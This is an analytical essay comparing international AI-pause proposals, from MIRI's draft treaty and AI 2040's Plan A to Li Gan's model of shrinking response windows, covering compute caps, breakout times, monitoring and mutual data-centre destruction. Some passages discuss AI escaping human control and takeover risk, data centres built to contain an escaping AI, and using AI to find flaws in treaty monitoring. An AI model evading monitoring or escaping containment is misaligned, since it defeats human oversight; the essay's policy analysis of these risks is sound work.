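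Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are involved. They estimate from the contributor lists in developers' technical reports that the leading companies employed about 5,000 researchers in 2025, of whom probably only hundreds were critical. This estimate covers only people already working at the frontier. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI.

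By one cited estimate, the invention of the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A single advance of that size would shorten the time 16 chips need to perform 10^24 FLOP from five years to about eight months, and other governments might have no warning of it.

### Models that already exist

The draft would let people keep using existing models, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They warn that if developers trained a model that could do great harm or automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as what they trained. This would be more invasive, and they are unsure how well it could work. Barnett and colleagues likewise expect rules on training to matter less once dangerous models exist.

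In their research agenda of May 2025, Barnett and Scher asked how long breakout time needs to be and how governments could lengthen it. A more drastic suggestion was that countries could reduce both their AI capabilities and their infrastructure, for instance by dismantling data centres and chip factories. The precedents they cite include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped existing warships. The draft agreement requires no such reduction in models and only limits how much further anyone may train them.

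The LessWrong essay gives its author's "gut instinct" that the world should destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. It argues that by September 2026 GPT-6 could drastically speed up AI research, although it could not yet improve itself without human help, and that permitting it under a pause would leave little room for error.

Deleting a model prevents its developer from using it as a starting point for a successor and competitors from distilling it. But it cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. The setback would probably be smaller, because the engineers would remember how they built the deleted models. A return to the JCPOA would have had the same weakness, because Iran's engineers would have kept what they had learned since Iran began to exceed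 the deal's limits.

Deletion would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count centrifuges in a store and seal the door, but a model the size of Kimi K3 fits on a single large hard drive, and no inspection could prove that nobody had kept a copy.

### Choosing the breakout time first

The essay's central proposal is to limit AI so that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The essay defines dangerous models as those that can improve themselves without human help, or that people could use to carry out biological attacks. The proposal is modeled on the JCPOA, whose negotiators also began with a target breakout time and worked back to the limits.

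The target is long because the author does not trust the estimates. If the coalition aims for three years and is badly wrong, the true breakout time might be one year, which the author considers about the minimum for slow institutions to react. An equally large error with a one-year target might leave only four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

By the author's estimates, current models are already too advanced for this target. At the current pace, the author thinks AI that fully improves itself is only one to two years away. Deleting every closed model would add at most six to eight months, which is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, for a total of 18 to 32 months. Only the upper part of that range reaches two years, so limits on chips would have to make up any shortfall. The author expects models and chips to trade off against each other,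 so a pause that permitted GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that permitted a weaker model and twice as many chips.

But the essay gives no method for estimating any of these times, and without one a coalition could not decide which models to delete or how many chips to allow. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred limits based on capabilities, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The essay's threshold would require that prediction, plus an estimate of how long a hostile team would take to cover the remaining distance.

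Aiming for a breakout time of three years does not guarantee at least one year, because estimates of breakout time can vary by much more than a factor of three. In the worked estimate for 100,000 chips, the choice of end point alone changed the result from 19 days to four years.

The margin is more robust to algorithmic progress. Suppose the limits on chips made a dangerous run take three years with today's methods, and the ban on research failed completely. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, a state would finish soonest by waiting ten months and then training for five. The total, 15 months, would still exceed the one-year target. If methods became sixty times as efficient each year, the top of MIRI's range for catching up with an existing model, the total would fall to ten months.

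The essay also draws a mistaken contrast between AI and uranium. The author argues that AI is harder to predict because each advance speeds up the next, whereas every pound of enriched uranium takes the same amount of work. The claim about uranium holds for repeated batches of the same product from the same raw material, but not for raising the level of enrichment, where about 90 per cent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 per cent.

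Once corrected, the comparison supports the proposal. The JCPOA held Iran's uranium at 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, because the last stretch of enrichment goes quickly. The proposal would hold AI well below the dangerous level for the same reason. But the negotiators with Iran could calculate how much work remained at each level, whereas no one has measured how much work separates GPT-6 from a model that can improve itself.

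### A threshold that can move down

Under this proposal, the authority in charge of the pause could tighten the limits at any time. If someone leaked a method that made AI 20 per cent more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete the most capable permitted model and return to its predecessor. If someone published the weights of a model above the threshold, the authority might reduce the number of chips that each company or government could hold.

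The MIRI draft has a similar mechanism for its own limits. The head of the coalition's technical body could change the training thresholds or the cap on chips immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting change, and a country with many chips would have reason to do so.

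Deleting models would be harder to agree on than reducing everyone's chips. Each deletion order would destroy a product that a company had spent heavily to build and that its customers relied on. The order would also fall mainly on whoever was ahead, so a developer with weaker models might gain by leaking a method. Chip reductions would spread the burden more evenly, and inspectors could check them.

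### Leaving with notice

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on ninety days' notice. For an AI agreement, Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice, while Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four. Notice periods in older arms control treaties also vary widely, from ninety days in the Chemical Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty.

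Finke bases the four-month notice period on the time xAI took to build Colossus. The period should be no longer than the fastest build, so that if a country outside the agreement were building a data centre to catch up, a member could resume training and stay ahead before the data centre was ready. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

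The remaining members want as much warning as possible, and the amount they would get depends mostly on the departing state's compute stock. The table adds the notice period to the time a training run the size of Grok 4's would take, assuming the state starts training only after the notice expires.

| Notice | Warning if the state has 100,000 chips | Warning if it has 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
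| 90 days, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 8 months | 3½ months |
| 4 months, as Finke recommends | 9 months | 4½ months |

For the larger stock, nearly all the warning comes from the notice period. Warning also doesn't guarantee a successful response. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It left in 2003 and did not test a bomb until 2006, yet other governments still failed to stop it.

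Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a departing state would have to spend the twelve months handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment while other members watched. It would remain open to attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues require departing states to decommission this hardware, although they decided against requiring that of members. A state that complied would have to rebuild almost everything before it could train a large model.

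A state that wanted to leave to train one would have little reason to comply, because complying would give its rivals a year's warning and require it to surrender the chips it needed. It would do better to break out without notice, or to stay in the agreement and cheat. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that members could adopt, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Without such measures, Finke's shorter and easier exit might give other governments more warning in practice, because a state would be more likely to use it.

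## AI 2040's Plan A: a pause during which chips accumulate

Both of those proposals would limit chips to slow a breakout. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let the world's stock of chips grow roughly ten-thousandfold while governments restricted what developers could do with them. Plan A predicts that this would make a hidden project hopelessly slow, but Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organization Forethought, argues that it would make an open breakout dangerously fast.

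The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan as a year-by-year story and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The nonprofit is known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the plan delays it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

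### Finding the chips, then adding more

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a detailed summary, describes how they find the chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the two governments account for every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. This threshold is far looser than the cap of 16 in MIRI's draft. Each country admits the other's inspectors, and all new training stops for the year. Developers can keep running existing models once inspectors have installed devices that check for forbidden training.

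Training resumes in 2030 under an international body called the Consortium. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. Developers must publish their research, and they improve their models mainly by using more chips. The Consortium prefers adding chips to improving methods because nobody can take back a leaked method, whereas a government can switch off a data centre. In 2035, when the best models match top human experts in every field, the ceiling stops rising for about five years while researchers work on making more capable AI safe.

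New chips go only to inspected sites, but many are made because AI and robots are by then building factories and data centres. Hamamoto puts the scenario's total in 2034 at 60 billion H100-equivalents, 300 times the roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. This resembles Samore's "creep-out" at declared nuclear sites, except that both countries would agree to it.

### How much could a country hide?

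The various figures for hidden chips measure different things. Astral Codex Ten gives the best-known one, that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent untracked. In the scenario itself, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began a competent effort one year before the agreement. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing, and the median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the scenario came out. The branch in which China cheats assumes only about 500,000. One likely reason for the difference is that the median doesn't account for later detection, and a larger project is easier to find.

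In that branch, the hidden project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after the pause begins. If the leading developers raced instead, they would make the same progress in about a year. AI 2040 attributes the difference mainly to chips. Before the agreement, about half of the world's 200 million chips would have been used for AI research, and a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of what the leading developers had.

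They also estimate that ten times as many chips would speed up this stage of AI development about fivefold. By that rule, a developer with a thirtieth of the chips would take 11 years to do one year's work, which is fairly close to the story's 14 years. The table applies the same rule to the other figures, starting from 14 years for 500,000 chips.

| Hidden stock | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents | Time to superintelligence |
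|---|---|---|---|
| Story in which China cheats | 0.25 per cent | 500,000 | 14 years |
| Median in the supplement | 0.75 per cent | 1.5 million | 6½ years |
| Upper limit in the main scenario | 1 per cent | 2 million | 5 years |
| Alexander's untraced chips | 1.5 per cent | 3 million | 4 years |

Alexander writes that a country with the missing 1.5 per cent would need "north of a decade" to succeed. By this rule, a project would take that long with the smaller stock of 500,000 chips, but would succeed within about four years with three million. The table is only a rough check, because the full model also includes how quickly published methods would reach the hidden project. Still, a project with six times as many chips should be much faster, so the two most quoted figures, 98.5 per cent traced and more than ten years to succeed, are probably inconsistent.

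AI 2040 estimates a chance of around 10 per cent that a hidden project would match top experts before 2040 without being discovered. The project would have few chips, and it could not easily use the expert-level models that everyone else was using, because monitors would notice forbidden research. AI 2040 expects that by 2040 better verification technology, including lie detectors, will have ruled out any such project.

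Past smuggling suggests that 500,000 chips is a plausible assumption. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was nearly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, though it would be only 0.3 per cent of the stock in 2029. However, inspectors might find many of the smuggled chips in large data centres, and a project that ran into the 2040s would need a secret supply of replacements.

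A much better training method would invalidate the whole estimate. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, and objects that Plan A would let the researchers publish it. Another replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having many chips, which would leave a small project with little to gain. The AI Futures Project also considers such a sudden leap unlikely, since people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

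Alexander argues that if a secret project using hidden chips would succeed after a decade or so, the rest of the world has to finish its safety research before then. The covert breakout time is therefore an upper limit on the length of the pause. If the hidden stock were three million chips, that time would run out before the pause at expert level began.

### What happens if the agreement fails

AI 2040 puts the chance that the agreement would dissolve or become seriously weaker by 2040 at about 50 per cent, about five times the chance it gives a hidden project of succeeding. If the agreement failed, states would be free to use the chips they had declared, and they would have far more of them than when it began.

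A compute overhang is computing capacity that rules keep from training stronger models but that its owners could quickly turn to that purpose. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson argues that Plan A would create an enormous one. The danger is an intelligence explosion, the self-sustaining speed-up of AI research that Tadepalli modelled. More chips would let more AI researchers work at once and run more experiments.

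Davidson takes the growth of the stock from the plan's supplement on computing, which expresses it in powers of ten. The stock grows by 10^0.7, or about fivefold, each year from 2030 to 2033, and by 10^0.1 to 10^0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Using the middle of the second range, and one more year of fast growth in 2033, gives:

growth from 2030 to the start of 2033 = 10^(3 × 0.7) = 10^2.1, or about 100 times

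growth from 2033 to 2040 = 10^(0.7 + 6 × 0.2) = 10^1.9, or about 100 times again

Each tenfold increase in chips makes the explosion five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times as fast and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

All the inputs are judgments. The growth rates come from a scenario in which the economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and the range for the later years puts the speed-up in 2040 anywhere from 240 to 1,600 times. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the starting length of one year is also a guess. The fivefold rule matters most, because the calculation applies it four times.

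| Speed-up from ten times as many chips | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4½ days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |

The rule may well weaken as the number of chips grows, because some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next. Trammell's doubts about dividing research among millions of virtual workers also apply here. Nobody has tested the rule at even a ten-thousandth of this scale, so a result of 14 hours seems too precise.

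But even the slower cases would be hard to respond to. The inspection procedure in MIRI's draft could take six days before anyone acted. That would leave nine days to respond to a 15-day breakout, and none to respond to one of four and a half days. Gan's formal model describes more generally how this response window narrows during a pause.

Banned AI methods, as well as chips, would accumulate during the pause. Companies could keep researching new methods as long as they published them, and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. More states and companies would also be able to attempt this, because public research and a larger stock of chips would let dozens of developers catch up with the leaders. Davidson expects each of them to worry that another will break the agreement first, and to be tempted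 to act before it does.

The harm from the overhang depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson notes that if an ordinary race were 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, making the explosion a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10 per cent, the plan could create a danger that did not exist before. Plan A's writers are closer to the first view. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance that AI would escape human control and take over in a race range from 45 to 90 per cent. A reader who thinks the risk is much lower has more reason to worry about the overhang.

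Domestic rules could produce a smaller version of the same problem. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, told a US Senate subcommittee that leading developers use around half of their chips for AI research, and that cutting this to about a tenth would slow the race. Companies could use the other chips to serve customers or do safety research, but they could also move them back at any time. That fivefold increase in research chips would make research about three times as fast by the authors' rule.

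### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A addresses the overhang through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada. As Forethought describes it, the chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same to China.

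Hamamoto describes a slightly different sequence, in which the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada if the agreement collapsed, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. This version depends less on anyone's willingness to punish a violation, because each side would have selfish reasons to seize the other's chips and to destroy its own before losing them. In either version, the targets are machines in a third country, so a president might be more willing to order such an attack than the strike on Chinese territory that MIRI's draft would require as a last resort.

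Davidson doubts, first, that the other side would discover a violation in time. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A side that cheated carefully would begin by compromising the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. It would then copy its improved weights and methods to another site as it worked, so that even if it lost its data centres, it would have a large lead when both sides began to rebuild. Davidson suggests that all AI systems should refuse to look for flaws in the monitoring, but concedes that the people who maintain it would need AI help to find those flaws.

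The plan includes a defence against copying. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the data centres have such slow outside connections that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards check that nobody leaves with a storage device. Alexander presents this as a way to contain an AI system that tries to escape, but it would also hinder a government trying to copy the weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take 20 years to transfer only over a connection slower than a dial-up modem. Models in 2035 would presumably be much larger, so their data centres could have faster connections and be just as safe. A new method is harder to contain than weights because it may fit on a few pages or in an engineer's memory.

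Destroying the data centres might also take too long. A state that planned to cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, prepare to disrupt its rival's forces, and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson would therefore keep each country's military well away from its own data centres. The arrangement becomes more complicated when a third power catches up. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share. China and Europe could then break the agreement together, and the United States could not stop them.

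Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a government would actually destroy a rival's data centres after a violation. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would keep China from destroying American data centres after an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's in return. China could instead keep its data centres and join the race.

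Attacking might even leave China further behind. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's AI computing and China 20 per cent. Both would also hold some chips in storage, safe from attack. These would be split in the same proportions as before the agreement, when the United States had 80 per cent and China 8. If each side destroyed the other's working data centres, China would fall from about half as much computing as the United States to a tenth as much.

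A state with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace its data centres, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. Plan A confines them to special zones where this would be possible, but Davidson points out that by then they would make up most of the physical economy. A leader would have to order their destruction within days, and accept the same in return, because of a danger that the leader's own advisers might dispute. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

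As one fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone checked it. This proposal also fits poorly with the rest of the plan, in which governments wait until about 2040 to trust AI with control of nuclear weapons. If the overhang had already cut breakout time to two weeks by 2033, governments would need these systems years earlier.

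The authors knew about the overhang before they published, because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. Their main answer was mutual destruction, and they have not published a full answer to the doubts about speed and willingness. The day after the release, Larsen (2026) listed suggestions for further work in *Plan A* and invited others to write detailed scenarios for competing plans. One suggestion was a version that meets Davidson's objection by limiting chips instead of methods, which Larsen thought might also be easier to enforce.

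### Freezing chips and letting software advance

Davidson prefers to start with a version in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories, and developers make progress slowly through better methods. The overhang would stop growing, so a breakdown in 2040 would start with roughly the same stock of chips as in 2030. A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement favours something similar and guesses that heavy restrictions on chips could by themselves provide 15 to 30 more years.

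Forethought lists two main drawbacks. With more chips, developers can build very large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read and check. If they had to get more out of the same chips, they might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. Davidson thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe, but that they would have better AI systems to help them if they had first scaled up using more chips.

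The other drawback of a freeze on chips is that methods, unlike chips, leak. Suppose training became three times as efficient each year, and every improvement reached a hidden project with 500,000 chips. After five years those chips could do the work of about 120 million using the original methods, more than the whole world was using for AI research at the start of 2029. This is an upper limit, because some improvements only help large projects and a freeze on chips would slow research. But the risk of leaks explains why Plan A restricts methods and adds chips. A large legal stock also makes a hidden one less valuable. In 2034, 500,000 chips would be less than a thousandth of one per cent of the scenario's total, whereas under a freeze they would stay at about a quarter of one per cent.

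Davidson suggests that developers could limit leaks by improving their security and favouring methods that work only with very large numbers of chips. They could also design chips and software for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on a hidden project's older hardware. No large developer has yet shown that it can make progress under all these restrictions.

| | Plan A: chips grow, methods restricted | Davidson's alternative: chips frozen, methods advance |
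|---|---|---|
| Chips available if the agreement fails in 2040 | About 10,000 times as many as in 2030 | About as many as in 2030 |
| Main benefit to a hidden project | Published methods that the Consortium has banned | Leaked methods that legal developers are using |
| Reasoning that people can read | Easier to keep | Harder to keep |
| Hardest thing to reverse | Destroying data centres and factories | Recalling methods that have spread |

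Freezing both would avoid some of these problems. The scenario includes this option as Plan S, which resembles MIRI's draft. According to Hamamoto, Plan A's proponents are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than their own plan. They recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, before researchers have made enough progress on safety. Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how quickly such agreements can fail.

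Davidson is unsure whether chips or software would be the safer route, but thinks governments should start with software because they could change course more easily. If they found they could not make the new methods safe, they could still build more data centres. If they started with chips and found they could not reliably detect violations or destroy data centres, they would have to persuade companies and voters to give up a large part of the economy.

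This is a strong argument about hardware, but it makes progress in software look easier to undo than it would be. If a new method turned out to be dangerous after hundreds of engineers had learned it, building more data centres would not remove that knowledge, and would give anyone who misused the method more chips to run it on.

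## Li Gan's model: how the time to respond shrinks during a pause

In the economist Li Gan's model of a pause, the growing stock of chips undermines the agreement while both countries are still keeping their promises, whereas Davidson's objection to Plan A is about what happens after an agreement fails. In the model's main example, the time a cheating country would need to catch up with its rival falls by more than half in two years. By month 19, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would burden each country more than the agreement benefits it.

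### Own research and copying

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. When the pause begins, the leader has just automated software engineering. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every task. These stages and several of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for American regulation in which the follower is China.

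The follower advances through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, learning from the leader by distilling its models, reading its papers or stealing its methods. Diffusion is fast while the leader is far ahead, because the follower has a lot to copy. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

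Let G be the gap between the two countries, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this monthly rate:

a + δG

The first term is constant, and the second falls as the gap closes. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens after:

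T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the halt begins, and ln is the natural logarithm. If diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is about 3.9. With a six-month lead, δ is then about 13.2 per cent a month, and the catch-up time is 1.59 ÷ 0.132, or 12 months. The table shows the gap over that year, measured in months of progress at the follower's original speed.

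| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan took the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then worked out how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent, so the formula does not show that a country six months behind would really need 12 months to catch up. Diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight. There is decent evidence for the lead, which fits the seven-month average lag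 that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, but none for the catch-up time, because no leading country has ever stopped.

A government could lengthen the catch-up time by protecting its companies' methods or restricting the follower's chips. By the simple formula, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

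The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. A follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research, which is slow, so the leader can stay ahead by matching that pace. In the main example, the leader could do this by using about 0.85 per cent of its computing to make AI more capable, instead of half. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, and it would have no time to respond if the follower sped up.

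### Why the time falls while both countries comply

A leader that pauses alone can stop for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same and they can stop for longer, which gives them more time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A joint pause lowers this to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months, 7 per cent if it lasts 24, and 2.3 per cent if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

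Longer pauses are harder to protect because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that each country's stock doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the stock, so potential research speed doubles every year. If the follower started a secret project a year into the pause, it would begin with the same models but do research twice as fast as one started at the beginning. An inspector comparing the two countries' best models would not detect this, because the models would not have changed.

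Doubling *a* in the formula halves *u* and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. In Gan's full model, chips keep accumulating during the breakout and better models speed up research. In this version, the follower needs 8.61 months to catch up if it breaks out after one year of the pause and 5.74 months if it breaks out after two.

A fixed deadline for detection therefore becomes too late as the pause goes on. If inspectors promised to discover any breakout within ten months, that would be soon enough on the first day of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to get ahead. But if the breakout began a year into the pause and the inspectors took the full ten months, the follower would have been ahead for more than a month by the time they discovered it. The IAEA does not have this problem with plutonium, because the time needed to turn it into bomb components does not fall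 as a country acquires more of it.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

An agreement needs breakouts to be detected in time, and it also needs each country to prefer complying to cheating and to prefer the agreement to having none. Gan represents these choices as a game between two countries. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless only one of them advances. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

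| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while the other waits | 20 per cent | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10 per cent | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40 per cent | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20 per cent | 0.6 |

If both pause, for example, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half the control, so the payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses or advances. Both therefore advance, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

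Monitoring changes this by making a breakout risky. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would discover an ongoing breakout, and w the response window in months. If monitors discover the breakout within the window, the other country resumes training and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to resume is believable because the other country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. Under Plan A, by contrast, a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would probably lose its own.

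The chance that a breakout stays secret throughout the window is e^(−mw). A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and compliance is worth 1.5 more. A country therefore complies if:

2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, which means m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating:

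27 × m ≤ 1.5, which means m ≤ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). The table shows how the loss grows to equal the gain, assuming the leader can resume training as soon as it discovers a breakout.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Least monitoring that deters a breakout | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
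| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In Li Gan's model, the time to respond falls to 6.89 months by month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but each country would do better by racing than by paying for monitors.

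### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs one month to resume training | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to resume training | 10.9 |
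| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader's own breakout time also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect on how long the agreement holds. Halving it lets the agreement hold until month 31.8. After that, the rest of the pause is shorter than the catch-up time, so a follower that broke out could not overtake the leader before the leader resumed training on schedule.

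Delay also shortens the agreement. It loses about four months if the leader needs a month to restart its training runs, and about eight if a government takes two months to confirm the evidence and act.

Equal safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the main simulations, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement required it to match the leader, the risk left after a 36-month pause would fall by 32 per cent. Gan applies the same cut to the game's 10 per cent risk, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Verifying the safety research would have its own cost, but the agreement would still last longer if the cost of monitoring rose by no more than 27 per cent.

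Gan assumes a six-month doubling for chips, which is probably too fast for a whole country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, and the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter doubles every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that a single company, OpenAI, grew its computing power about that fast in 2024 and 2025, at roughly fourfold a year. If Gan's equations are refitted to a nine-month doubling, the agreement would last until about month 27.

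A pause could also change how fast the stocks grow, which Gan's model does not account for. Companies that could not train stronger models might buy fewer chips, or an agreement could limit new chips. If the stocks stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement would have no expiry date. Under Plan A, the stock would at first grow slightly faster than Gan assumes, so the catch-up time would at first shrink slightly faster too.

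### When the follower has more chips

The follower in the main example needs 12 months mostly because it depends on copying. Its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's chips. Gan also models followers that start equally far behind and at the same speed, but get more of that speed from their own research.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Its own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
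|---|---|---|---|
| 81 per cent | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61 per cent | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41 per cent | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | Cannot start |

A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without copying anything. This is shorter than its six-month lag because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so no agreement could start at the baseline cost. At half that cost, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for an agreement to start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

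China may be further along this table than the main example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If Chinese developers used their chips as well as American developers do, a seventh as many chips would give them about 0.37 of the American research speed. The catch-up time would then be about eight months, and the agreement could last only until between month 2.5 and month 8. Chinese developers may get less out of each chip, for example because of slower connections or less experienced engineers. If they don't, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year catch-up time is too long, and the date Gan derives from it is too late.

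If the two countries start with equally capable models, any breakout immediately puts the cheater ahead, and no amount of monitoring can deter it in the basic game. Gan therefore considers how large a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if a decisive lead takes only six months.

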